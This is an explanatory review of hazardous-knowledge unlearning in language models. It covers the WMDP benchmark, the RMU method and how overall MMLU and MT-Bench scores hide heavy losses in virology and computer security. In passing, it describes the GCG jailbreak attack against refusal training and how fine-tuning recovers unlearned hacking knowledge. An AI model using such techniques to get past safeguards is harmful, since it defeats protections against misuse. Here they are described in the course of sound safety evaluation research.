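# Whether general capability benchmarks detect the usefulness lost when hazardous knowledge is unlearned

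## What is hazardous-knowledge unlearning, and how is preserved usefulness usually checked?

Large language models learn from text, some of which is relevant to making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Hazardous-knowledge unlearning changes a trained model, called the base model, so that it loses this kind of knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. The result is called the unlearned model. Developers want it to be no help with mass harm and to stay as useful as before for everything else.

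To check that a model is still useful after unlearning, researchers mostly use broad tests of academic knowledge and chat ability, each of which gives one overall score. The harmless fields closest to the hazard (ordinary virology for bioweapons, defensive computer security for hacking) make up a small part of those tests. A model could therefore lose much of its ability in those fields while its overall score barely changed. Whether this happens depends on the unlearning method and on what the tests contain.

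### Why developers want removal and not only refusal

The usual safeguard is refusal training, in which developers fine-tune a model on examples until it declines harmful requests. The knowledge stays in the model, though, and attackers keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get past the refusal. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) give this as their main reason for preferring unlearning. They also object to filtering hazardous documents out of the training text, because an attacker can put the information back by fine-tuning the model. They argue that a company that keeps its model's weights private and sells access over the internet can instead run unlearning as the last step before serving the model, so that even a successful jailbreak can't extract the hazardous knowledge.

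Their evidence for this is suggestive but thin in places. They used GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of nonsense text that makes a model begin the answer the attacker wants. GCG succeeded in fewer than 50 steps against the original version of Yi-34B, an open chat model, but after 2,500 steps the unlearned version still produced only gibberish. However, they tried only one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt. They also trained simple classifiers to read the right answers from the unlearned model's internal states, and these did only slightly better than guessing.

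When they unlearned hazardous knowledge from Mistral-7B and then fine-tuned the model on hacking-related text, its score on hazardous cybersecurity questions recovered. They concede that their method "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". The case for removal is therefore strongest where outsiders can't modify the weights, which is the setting they had in mind.

They also expected removal to sacrifice some useful knowledge, because much scientific knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it helps both defenders and attackers. They proposed that companies give vetted virologists and security professionals access to the base model and everyone else access to the unlearned one.

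### WMDP, the test of what should go

The benchmark in the paper's title, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy or WMDP, is a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each: 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at least two experts from different organisations checked each one, and the whole set cost more than $200,000. (The numbers changed early on. In the Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, the announcement of the first release, the set has 4,157 questions.)

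WMDP tests a proxy for hazardous knowledge, because a public list of questions about real weapons recipes would itself be a hazard. Its questions cover knowledge that is a precursor, neighbour or component of the dangerous kind. Li and colleagues divide knowledge into three bands. The first is general biology and general computer security, which unlearning should preserve. The second, which WMDP tests, is expert-level virology, reverse genetics and the groundwork for finding software vulnerabilities. The third is actual weapons instructions, which the dataset excludes. They hope that a model stripped of the second band can't reach the third. To check this, they withheld 122 biology questions that they judged too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model, scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

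Because of this design, the knowledge targeted for unlearning is very close to legitimate science. For example, WMDP-Bio contains 228 questions on viral vectors, which the WMDP paper credits with significant benefits for gene therapy.

The model receives a question with options A to D, and an automatic scorer takes the letter the model rates most probable as its answer. Random guessing would score about 25%. According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker, but a high score doesn't show that a model could help one, because it may be unable to combine the facts it knows.

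An unlearning method that lowers accuracy on WMDP-Cyber to 25%, the score expected from guessing, has probably removed some harmless knowledge too. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) includes a human rating of 128 WMDP-Cyber questions, which found that 20 did not test dangerous knowledge. The paper's base model scored 58%. If it kept that accuracy on the 20 harmless questions and guessed on the other 108, it would score about 30%.

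### RMU, step by step

During unlearning, a method needs forget data, which is text representing the hazardous knowledge to remove, and usually retain data, which is benign text used to preserve the rest of the model's behaviour. The retain test is a separate set of benign questions that the model answers after unlearning, so it has no influence on how the model changes.

Li and colleagues published WMDP with an unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which many later papers use as a baseline. As a model reads, each of its layers turns every token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, called activations, and the next layer computes from that list. RMU interferes with these activations and does not use the model's final answers as a training signal.

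The procedure starts with two copies of the model, one frozen and one open to change, and a choice of layer $\ell$, which was 7 for Zephyr-7B. It then draws a random direction $\mathbf{u}$, a vector of length one whose entries come from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and keeps that direction for the whole run. The forget loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f}\left\| M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\cdot\mathbf{u}\right\|_2^2\right]$$

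Here $x_f$ is a piece of forget text with $L_f$ tokens, $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ for token $t$ in the model being trained, and $c$ sets the length of the target vector. The loss measures how far the activations on hazardous text are from that arbitrary vector, and training shrinks this distance. After training, the later layers receive nearly the same meaningless vector for every token in a sentence about viral genetics.

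The direction of the vector seems to matter little. RMU's predecessor, CUT, steered activations toward those the model produces when imitating a novice, but a random direction worked just as well. Further experiments convinced the researchers that the gain came from making the activations larger, which later layers then can't process.

The retain loss pulls the other way:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r}\left\| M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\right\|_2^2\right]$$

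This is the distance between the two copies' activations on the same benign text. It is exactly zero at the start, when the copies are identical, and grows only as the forget loss begins to disturb benign text too. Training minimises the weighted sum

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\cdot\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how heavily disturbance of benign text counts against the model. The authors tuned it separately for each model. For Zephyr-7B they used $\alpha = 1200$ and $c = 6.5$; for Yi-34B they used 350 and 300.

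RMU is a small intervention that updates weights only in layer $\ell$ and the two layers before it. Its authors searched over runs of 150 to 500 batches. To unlearn both biology and cybersecurity, they alternated updates between the two subjects. They did not unlearn chemistry because they doubted that the safety gain would outweigh the loss of general ability.

Unlearning does not use the WMDP questions themselves. The biology forget data are the PubMed papers that the question-writers worked from, and the cybersecurity forget data are GitHub passages that a second language model screened for offensive content. How closely this text matches the questions varies. *SHRED* (2026) reports that a keyword from the correct answer appears somewhere in the forget text for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and that many of those matches are coincidences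 of wording. The retain data are Wikitext, a general collection of Wikipedia articles.

The forget and retain losses don't distinguish between subjects, so neither marks introductory virology as something to keep. The retain loss directly constrains the model only on the retain text. The effect on any other passage depends on whether the model represents it more like the forget text or more like the retain text.

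### MMLU and MT-Bench, the tests of what should stay

Li and colleagues defined successful unlearning as a lower score on WMDP with steady scores on two general benchmarks, which they used to measure whether the model stayed useful.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics and US history to law and professional medicine. Much of the material comes from practice questions for real exams, such as the US medical licensing exam. The test portion has 14,079 questions, with at least 100 per subject. As with WMDP, each question has four options, the letter the model rates most probable counts as its answer, and guessing gives 25%. Crowd workers without special training got 34.5%, and Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues estimate that experts would get about 90%.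 Results can be broken down by subject, but people quote the overall accuracy.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, which tests conversation with 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, maths, coding, science knowledge, and humanities and social science knowledge. Each question has a follow-up. For example, one asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 grades the reply to each turn out of ten, and the final score is the average over all 160 turns.

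As a judge in head-to-head comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with human experts about as often as they agreed with one another (85% and 81% of the time, leaving out ties). It was a poor judge of maths, though, and with the default prompt it accepted a wrong answer as right in 14 of 20 trials.

MMLU and MT-Bench measure different things, which is the argument for using both. In Zheng and colleagues' results, LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training, scored 47.0 on MMLU and 2.61 on MT-Bench. A smaller related model trained on a few thousand good conversations scored 37.3 on MMLU but 5.95 on MT-Bench.

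### The result that made the pairing standard

Li and colleagues ran RMU on three open models and, on Zephyr-7B, compared it with three earlier unlearning methods (LLMU, SCRUB and SSD). WMDP and MMLU scores are percentages.

| Model | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, base | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 | 7.33 |
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 59.5 | 39.5 | 44.7 | 1.00 |
| Zephyr-7B, SCRUB | 43.8 | 39.3 | 51.2 | 1.43 |
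| Zephyr-7B, SSD | 50.2 | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.48 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 | 7.10 |
| Yi-34B, base | 75.3 | 49.7 | 72.6 | 7.65 |
| Yi-34B, RMU | 30.7 | 29.0 | 70.6 | 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, base | 74.8 | 52.0 | 68.2 | 8.30 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, RMU | 34.0 | 30.8 | 67.1 | 8.17 |

After unlearning with RMU, Zephyr-7B's score falls from 63.7 to 31.2 on WMDP-Bio, which tests hazardous biology knowledge. Its general scores fall much less, from 58.1 to 57.1 on MMLU and from 7.33 to 7.10 on MT-Bench. Guessing earns 25% on WMDP-Bio and MMLU, so it is fairer to compare margins above chance. The model lost about 84% of that margin on WMDP-Bio and about 3% on MMLU, which made the removal look precise.

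Together, MMLU and MT-Bench can detect a model that unlearning has broken outright. After unlearning with SCRUB, one of the older methods, Zephyr-7B scores 51.2 on MMLU, which on its own might suggest moderate damage, but its MT-Bench score of 1.43 means that it can hardly hold a conversation. The comparison probably favors RMU somewhat, because SCRUB and SSD were developed for image classifiers and Li and colleagues had to adapt them. They also found that scores on two individual MMLU subjects, virology and computer security, fell far more than the average.

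### One MMLU score is still the usual check

Later papers mostly kept the overall MMLU score and dropped the breakdown, and often MT-Bench with it. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that also suppresses the paraphrases a model would otherwise fall back on. Its WMDP experiment on Zephyr-7B reports accuracy on biology, cybersecurity and MMLU, with MMLU as the only "retain" score. The base model gets 0.58 on MMLU, RMU 0.55 and the better version of the new method 0.54, and the paper compares the methods on gaps of that size. It is a little surprising that the paper doesn't also question its measure of usefulness on WMDP, since much of it argues that standard automatic metrics give a false picture of forgetting.

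Pan and Wang (2026), in *ICCU*, attach written refusal rules to the model when it is used, without changing its weights. For the WMDP task, they check general ability on all MMLU subjects and also report the share of MMLU questions that the system wrongly refuses. On Qwen3-14B, a newer open model, MMLU accuracy falls from 0.747 to 0.733 when the model checks the rules and answers in a single call, and 2.8% of questions are refused.

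In their experiments, RMU lowers MMLU to 0.599 on Qwen3-14B and to 0.264 on Llama-3-8B, the latter barely above guessing. They unlearned biology, cybersecurity and chemistry one after another, which is a harsher setup, and it isn't clear how closely they tuned RMU to each model. Still, the one-point loss on Zephyr-7B seems to reflect a particular well-tuned run rather than how RMU performs in general.

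Work on quite different techniques follows the same practice. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports that the WMDP-Cyber score fell from 43.10 to 26.47 while the MMLU score fell from 58.90 to 58.05. Even *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), which describes its MMLU evaluation as focused on topics similar to biosecurity and cybersecurity, gives a single MMLU column in its results. These few papers can't establish how common the practice is, but they come from separate groups with little in common apart from the benchmark.

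Some authors now treat MMLU as part of WMDP. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) and *UnlearningSoup* (2026) call it the benchmark's "retained" dataset or set. That wording blurs the difference between retain data, which is used in training, and the test of what was retained, because RMU never trained on MMLU. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) uses general facts from Wikidata as the retain data and MMLU only to monitor side effects "outside the target domain".

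## What do MMLU and MT-Bench detect, and what do they miss?

MMLU and MT-Bench detect general collapse well. The clearest case is LLMU, an older method that trains a model to predict the forget text badly. When Li and colleagues applied it to Zephyr-7B, the model's MT-Bench score fell from 7.33 to 1.00 and its MMLU score from 58.1 to 44.7. MT-Bench grades start at 1, so the judge gave nearly every reply the lowest possible grade. LLMU also left most of the hazardous knowledge in place.

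As with SCRUB, MMLU alone would have understated the damage, because 44.7 is still almost 20 points above guessing. SSD showed the opposite pattern. Zephyr-7B kept a passable 5.48 on MT-Bench, but its MMLU score fell to 40.7, a loss of more than half its margin above chance.

### The case for general benchmarks

Much of MMLU's appeal is that it is quick and easy to run. Tuning an unlearning method requires a usefulness score as well as a hazard score for every candidate setting. For LLMU, Li and colleagues searched 36 combinations of four learning rates, three run lengths and three forget weights, and they searched another 36 for SSD. MMLU takes one short pass through the model per question, and a program marks the answers, so running it on every candidate is practical.

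The scores are also easy to compare between papers. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can change a model's answers, so Li and colleagues used a fixed version of a public evaluation program to keep the prompts the same. Anyone who uses the same version can compare their own scores with those in the paper. A new virology test has no published scores to compare against, so its developers have to produce baseline scores for every model and every rival method themselves.

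MMLU's breadth is also useful because nobody knows in advance where unlearning will do damage, and a small fall in the score limits how many subjects can have collapsed. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 5,700 questions and left 8,342 unreviewed, so the test set in circulation has 14,042, slightly fewer than the original paper gives. RMU's one-point fall on Zephyr-7B therefore means about 140 fewer correct answers. A 100-question subject that drops from 58% to guessing (25%) loses 33. Unless the model improved somewhere, at most about four subjects of that size can have collapsed, and most of the other 53 must be more or less intact.

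A stable MMLU average after unlearning is good evidence that a model kept its knowledge of history and mathematics, but poor evidence about virology and computer security. Any damage is likely to be concentrated in a few small subjects like these, which have little effect on the average.

### What RMU does to each subject

Li and colleagues published percentage scores for MMLU overall and for four of its subjects. Virology and computer security are the closest to what RMU removes, while college biology and college computer science are less closely related.

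| Model | College biology | Virology | College computer science | Computer security | All MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, base | 68.1 | 52.4 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 58.1 |
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 54.2 | 37.4 | 43.0 | 53.0 | 44.7 |
| Zephyr-7B, SCRUB | 53.5 | 40.3 | 48.0 | 62.0 | 51.2 |
| Zephyr-7B, SSD | 46.5 | 38.0 | 35.0 | 52.0 | 40.7 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 63.2 | 25.9 | 49.0 | 45.0 | 57.1 |
| Yi-34B, base | 88.9 | 57.2 | 63.0 | 84.0 | 72.6 |
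| Yi-34B, RMU | 84.0 | 22.3 | 57.0 | 46.0 | 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, base | 82.6 | 50.0 | 64.0 | 80.0 | 68.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, RMU | 81.3 | 34.3 | 67.0 | 58.0 | 67.1 |

After RMU, Zephyr-7B scores 25.9% in virology, about the same as random guessing, and its computer security score drops by 20 points. Yi-34B loses even more, with virology slightly below chance and computer security down from 84% to 46%. Mixtral loses less than Yi-34B, dropping 16 points in virology and 22 in computer security. College biology falls by 5 points or less on all three models.

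The next table gives the share of each model's margin above chance that RMU removed, on the hazardous questions and on the benign ones.

| Model | WMDP-Bio | MMLU virology | MMLU college biology | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 84% | 97% | 11% | 83% | 50% |
| Yi-34B | 89% | all of it | 8% | 84% | 64% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 82% | 63% | 2% | 79% | 40% |

RMU was somewhat selective in cybersecurity, where it reduced ordinary security knowledge clearly less than hazardous knowledge. It was mostly unselective in biology. On Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, it removed textbook virology at least as thoroughly as the expert-level material it targeted. Many of MMLU's virology questions come from a textbook, *Human Virology*, and some are as simple as picking the right description of a pandemic.

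Li and colleagues acknowledged this, writing that RMU "unlearns too much" and listing better precision as future work. However, their abstract cites biology and computer science as areas where general ability survived, which holds for the two college subjects but not for the two subjects closest to the hazardous knowledge. The contrast between virology and college biology suggests that the damage is smaller in subjects further from the hazardous topic, though four subjects are too few to show how it declines.

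Overall MMLU scores and scores in subjects close to the hazardous knowledge can rank unlearning methods in opposite orders, and most papers report only the overall score. RMU scores at least 6 points higher on overall MMLU than the three older methods in the table, but it scores lowest in virology and computer security. SCRUB leaves Zephyr-7B with 40.3 in virology and 62.0 in computer security, compared with 25.9 and 45.0 for RMU. This doesn't make SCRUB the better method, since it left much more of the hazardous biology knowledge in place and ruined the model's ability to hold a conversation.

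### How much one subject moves the total

The overall MMLU score is a weighted average, so the effect of any one subject is simple to work out. If subject $s$ has $n_s$ of the $N$ questions, and accuracy on it changes by $\Delta_s$, then accuracy over all the questions pooled together changes by

$$\Delta_{\text{MMLU}} = \sum_s \frac{n_s}{N}\,\Delta_s$$

MMLU has $N = 14{,}042$ questions. The base and RMU virology scores of all three models match whole numbers of right answers out of 166 (87 and 43 for Zephyr-7B, 95 and 37 for Yi-34B, 83 and 57 for Mixtral). The computer security scores are all whole percentages, which fits a subject with 100 questions. With these counts, virology makes up about 1.2% of MMLU and computer security about 0.7%.

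After unlearning, Zephyr-7B answered 44 fewer virology questions correctly. It went from fairly competent in virology to guessing, but its pooled MMLU score fell by only 0.31 points because the benchmark has 14,042 questions. Even if it had got every virology question wrong, the score would have fallen by 0.62 points.

Some evaluators instead average the 57 subject scores, which gives small subjects more weight and raises virology's to 1/57, or about 1.8%. With this method, the collapse in virology lowers Zephyr-7B's average by 0.46 points. The table adds computer security and compares both calculations with the fall in MMLU that Li and colleagues reported.

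| Model | Virology answers lost (of 166) | Computer security answers lost (of 100) | Effect of both on pooled MMLU | Effect of both on subject average | Reported fall in MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 44 | 20 | 0.46 | 0.82 | 1.0 |
| Yi-34B | 58 | 38 | 0.68 | 1.28 | 2.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 26 | 22 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 1.1 |

These two subjects account for between a third and a half of the reported fall if the total pools all questions, and for 60% to 80% if the total averages subjects. Either way, a good part of the apparent slight loss of general ability is a heavy loss in these two subjects.

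The overall MMLU score doesn't show which subjects a model got worse at. A one-point fall could mean that the model became one point worse at everything, which hardly anyone would notice in use, or that it lost virology and most of computer security and was otherwise nearly unchanged, which a virologist would notice immediately.

This affects how people develop methods as well as how they report them. A team that tunes a method by keeping the run with the lowest WMDP score among those with good MMLU scores has no reason to favour a run that preserves virology knowledge. Preserving it adds 0.3 points to the MMLU score, and a chance change in, say, professional law could add more. RMU and the new method in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* differ by one point, but they could likewise perform very differently in the adjacent fields.

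### Sampling error in the overall scores

Sampling error is a separate reason to be careful with small differences. If MMLU's questions are a random draw from a larger pool of possible questions, the standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ questions is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Zephyr-7B scores 58.1% on MMLU's 14,042 questions, with a standard error of 0.42 points. The collapse in virology lowers that score by 0.31 points, which is less than the standard error. The standard error of the difference between two such independent scores is about 0.6 points.

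However, those figures overstate the noise, because the base model and the unlearned model take the same test, and only questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the change in score. If $b$ questions flip from right to wrong and $c$ flip from wrong to right, the standard error of the change is roughly $\sqrt{b+c}/N$. Suppose $b = 420$ and $c = 280$, which are invented counts that match Zephyr-7B's net loss. The standard error is then 0.19 points, so a one-point fall is clearly real. An evaluator needs the answers to individual questions for this calculation, because $b$ and $c$ can't be recovered from the two total scores.

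So sampling error is probably the smaller of the two problems. A test ten times as long as MMLU, with the same mix of subjects, would have a standard error of 0.13 points, and a collapse in virology accuracy would still move the score by 0.3. An evaluator could then be fairly sure that something had changed but would not know what.

MT-Bench has both problems more severely, since it has only 80 questions and only ten of them concern science. If the model's grade on one question fell from 8 to 1 for both replies, the overall score would fall by 7/80, or 0.09. RMU lowered the MT-Bench score by 0.23 on Zephyr-7B, 0.06 on Yi-34B and 0.13 on Mixtral, which Li and colleagues read as rough preservation with some degradation. That reading seems fair. If grades vary between questions with a standard deviation of about 2 points (a guess), the standard error on the score is 0.22, so even the fall on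 Zephyr-7B is about what a different choice of questions could produce.

Of the two tests, only MT-Bench requires written answers. An evaluator who relies on the pair may therefore never read an unlearned model's written answer to an ordinary question about viruses or network defence, unless one of MT-Bench's ten science questions comes close. MMLU's multiple-choice questions on virology and security are the closest check, but they don't test explaining, troubleshooting or giving advice.

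### Unlearning law, physics and economics

Li and colleagues also built a second benchmark out of MMLU itself, which shows a different weakness of the total. They unlearned some of its subjects and tried to keep the rest, in three settings:

- **Physics.** They removed high school, conceptual and college physics, and used college and high school mathematics as the neighbours to preserve.
- **Law.** They removed international and professional law, with jurisprudence as the neighbour.
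- **Economics.** They removed high school macroeconomics and microeconomics, with econometrics as the neighbour.

The forget data came from openly licensed textbooks, from high school to graduate level, split into paragraphs with most equations and exercises left out. The topics were chosen because they seemed relatively separate from the rest of MMLU.

Law was evidently less separate from the hazardous knowledge than it seemed. After unlearning, accuracy on jurisprudence fell from 71.3% to 37.0%, a loss of about three quarters of its margin above chance. Accuracy on the full MMLU fell from 58.6% to 54.5%.

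The drop in the total is large here, unlike in the biology and cybersecurity experiments, but it's no easier to interpret. The jurisprudence scores fit a fall from 77 to 40 right answers out of 108, which accounts for 0.26 of the 4.1 points lost. The remaining 3.8 points come from the other subjects, including international and professional law, which Li and colleagues wanted the model to lose. Because full MMLU includes those two subjects, successful unlearning itself lowers the score meant to measure usefulness.

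The 4.1-point drop includes both intended forgetting and collateral loss (benign ability lost although nobody meant to remove it). Treating it all as collateral loss penalizes the method for removing what it was meant to remove, while treating it all as intended overlooks the near-destruction of jurisprudence, which the method should have left alone. The first mistake is simple to fix in this experiment, because MMLU labels every question by subject and the evaluator can leave the forgotten subjects out of the average. That doesn't fix the second, because jurisprudence would still be one small subject out of 55.

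Unlearning worked much better for physics than for law. Scores on college and high school physics dropped a lot, while the mathematics scores and the MMLU total changed only slightly. The reason for the difference isn't obvious. One possibility is that the physics forget text had little in common with mathematics questions because it had lost most of its equations, whereas legal textbooks and jurisprudence questions presumably share most of their vocabulary. If that's right, the method wasn't more precise in physics, and testing a subject closer to the physics text than mathematics might have shown more damage.

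### A total taken for a science score

Readers can also mistake the MMLU total for a narrower measure than it is. In *SoSBENCH*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested whether models comply with 3,000 harmful requests, 500 in each of six scientific fields. GPT-5 judged whether each reply broke a safety policy. They tested Zephyr-7B and Mixtral before and after RMU, and concluded that unlearning reduces risk but may harm performance on science-intensive tasks.

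The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is a column of overall MMLU scores that Li and colleagues had already published, and MMLU covers law and history as well as science. The conclusion is probably true, given what happened to virology, but the *SoSBENCH* figures are not new evidence for it.

Jiang and colleagues found that RMU has a narrow effect on harmful replies. The share of biology requests that got a policy-violating reply fell from 93.0% to 87.0% for Zephyr-7B and from 79.2% to 57.2% for Mixtral. In the other five fields, no rate changed by more than 3 percentage points. The test can't establish whether knowledge of medicine and pharmacology survived intact, because the judge's instructions treat any direct compliance as a violation, even if the answer is only partly correct. A model that had become much worse at pharmacology could keep the same rate by confidently giving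 poor answers.

### How noisy a single subject is

Reporting the adjacent subjects separately, as Li and colleagues did, solves the dilution problem without extra testing, because anyone who runs MMLU already has these scores. But the separate scores are much noisier. With 166 questions, Zephyr-7B's virology score of 52.4 has a standard error of 3.9 points, so a 95% interval extends about 8 points either way. For computer security, with 100 questions, it extends more than 9 points either way.

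The losses in the adjacent subjects are too large to be explained by sampling error. All six drops (two subjects on three models) are about three standard errors or more, even under the pessimistic assumption that the scores before and after unlearning are independent. This calculation leaves out variation between unlearning runs, since RMU draws a new random direction each time, but that variation seems unlikely to explain drops this large on three different models.

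Scores that suggest little was lost should be read with caution. Zephyr-7B's score in college biology fell by 4.9 points, or 7 answers out of 144. The standard error on that difference is about 5.6 points, so the data are compatible with anything from no loss to a loss of 15 points. Yi-34B also lost 7 answers and Mixtral lost 2, which suggests a small but real loss. In college computer science, the three models' scores fell by 1 point, fell by 6 and rose by 3, and none of these changes is informative.

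A single MMLU subject can therefore show that a model's accuracy in a field has collapsed, but it can't confirm that accuracy is unchanged to within 10 points. A purpose-built test would need several hundred questions to do that.

### Faulty virology questions

Most of MMLU's virology questions seem to be defective. Gema and colleagues had 14 experts review 100 randomly chosen questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, tracing them to their original source where possible. The experts checked whether the question and its options were clear, whether exactly one option was correct, and whether that option matched MMLU's answer key.

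Of the 100 MMLU virology questions, 57 had faults. The answer key was wrong in 33, 14 were unclear, 4 had more than one correct answer, and the rest had other faults. (The paper's text gives slightly different figures for the first two, 30 and 15.) Gema and colleagues suspect that many of the wrong keys were introduced when the textbook's questions were converted into MMLU's format. These judgments are somewhat subjective, and agreement between three checkers on virology was only moderate to good (a Cohen's kappa of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give).

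*Are We Done with MMLU?* estimates that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain errors, or about 900, and reports errors in 57% of the virology questions it examined. If that rate holds for all 166 virology questions, the subject has about a tenth of MMLU's faulty questions but little more than a hundredth of all its questions. Virology's errors therefore affect the total score only mildly, but the subject that evaluators would most want as a close check on biological unlearning has the highest error rate in the benchmark.

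Wrong answer keys limit how high a model can score on virology. The ten strong models that Gema and colleagues compared, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored between 55% and 60% on all the virology questions, but between 86% and 93% on the questions without errors. Li and colleagues' results show the same pattern. GPT-4, which they tested for comparison, scored 93.9% on college biology but 58.2% on virology, hardly better than Yi-34B's 57.2%. The usable range of the virology score therefore runs from 25% to about 60%, and Yi-34B fell from near the top of that range to the bottom after unlearning.

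The faulty questions could not have produced the apparent damage, because the same keys apply before and after unlearning. If anything, they hide some of the loss. Take 100 virology questions with the proportions above. A model with intact virology knowledge gets about 39 of the 43 sound questions right, but almost none of the 33 with a wrong key, since it picks the true answer and the scorer marks it wrong. A model that guesses gets about 11 of the sound questions and 8 of the miskeyed ones. Losing all knowledge of virology thus lowers the score by 28 marks on the sound questions and raises it by 8 on the miskeyed ones, for a net loss of 20 on these 76 questions. With correct keys, the loss would be about 50.

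This assumes that the model hasn't memorised the wrong answers in MMLU's key. In professional law and formal logic, Gema and colleagues found that models did as well or better on the faulty questions than on the sound ones, which they take as possible evidence of memorisation. If a model had memorised some of the virology answers, part of its drop in score after unlearning would come from forgetting those answers rather than from losing knowledge of virology. There's no direct evidence of this for the three models unlearned with RMU.

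Flawed questions distort comparisons between methods even more. Ranking models only on the sound virology questions moved Llama 3.1 405B from 16th place to joint first. A gap of a few points between two unlearning methods on this subject, such as SCRUB (40.3) and SSD (38.0), means almost nothing.

An evaluator could partly fix this by scoring unlearned models on the 43 sound questions and the 33 miskeyed ones, using the corrected answers the checkers suggested. With those 76 questions, the standard error would be almost 6 points, which is small enough to confirm a collapse on the scale of Zephyr-7B's but too large to choose between two methods that both do moderately well.

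The computer security questions are more reliable, since Gema and colleagues don't include the subject in their list of those with error rates above 10%. College chemistry is on that list, with more than 20% of its questions faulty, and it would be the natural subject for checking whether unlearning knowledge of chemical weapons also damaged closely related knowledge.

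## How far does the loss spread beyond the hazardous topic?

Li and colleagues' four MMLU subjects can't show how quickly RMU's damage shrinks with distance from the hazardous topic. To measure this, Rinberg, Bhalla and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, wrote several hundred thousand questions at measured distances from the WMDP topics and averaged the losses at each distance. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, instead searched for individual benign questions that an unlearned model can no longer answer.

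The first approach can estimate how much a model has lost. The second can prove that particular losses exist, but can't by itself show how often an ordinary user would run into them.

### Loss as a function of distance

Rinberg and colleagues begin with one concept, meaning a set of facts such as those about cholera, and compare two models on it. Let $\theta$ be the base model, $\theta'$ the unlearned model, and $U(\theta, c)$ the share of questions about concept $c$ that a model answers correctly. The knowledge-delta is the difference:

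$$\Delta_U(\theta,\theta')(c) = U(\theta,c) - U(\theta',c)$$

If the base model gets four of five cholera questions right and the unlearned model gets two, the knowledge-delta for cholera is 0.4, where a positive value means a loss.

They then need a distance $d(c, c')$ between the concept that a developer wants to remove and any other concept. It can be any non-negative score that grows as two concepts have less to do with each other. The ripple curve gives the average knowledge-delta at each distance $x$:

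$$\mathcal{R}_c(x) = \frac{1}{|K_x|}\sum_{c' \in K_x}\Delta_U(\theta,\theta')(c'), \qquad K_x = \{c' : d(c,c') = x\}$$

Unlike an overall MMLU score, the curve shows the delta at each distance from the target. Rinberg and colleagues expect a good method to produce large deltas near the target and small ones far away, but they don't specify what the curve should look like in between.

To build the test, which they call RippleBench-Bio, they go through four steps:

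1. **Find the topic.** Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from the company Anthropic, reads each of the 1,273 WMDP-Bio questions and names the Wikipedia-style topic behind it. A question about how anthrax toxin is produced, for example, becomes *Bacillus anthracis*. Many questions share a topic, so this step yields 584 seed topics.
2. **Rank the neighbours.** A search tool built on a copy of English Wikipedia from April 2025 converts every article into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings near each other. For each seed topic it returns the 1,000 closest articles in order. An article's position in that list is its distance.
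3. **Write the questions.** Claude Sonnet 4 extracts five to ten facts from each article and turns them into five multiple-choice questions with four options each.
4. **Test the models.** The base model and the unlearned model answer the same questions, and the differences in accuracy give the curve.

Rinberg and colleagues illustrate what the distances mean with one seed topic, *Influenza B virus*.

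| Rank | Their description | Example articles |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Core | *Influenza A virus*, *H3N2* |
| 10–50 | Near or dual-use | *Avian influenza*, *Viral pneumonia* |
| 50–100 | Adjacent | *Enterovirus*, *Rhinovirus* |
| 100–250 | Same sub-domain | *Virus-like particle*, *Positive-strand RNA virus* |
| 250–500 | General biomedical context | *Herd immunity*, *DNA sequencing* |
| 500 and above | Unrelated | *Berkeley DB*, *Lists of films* |

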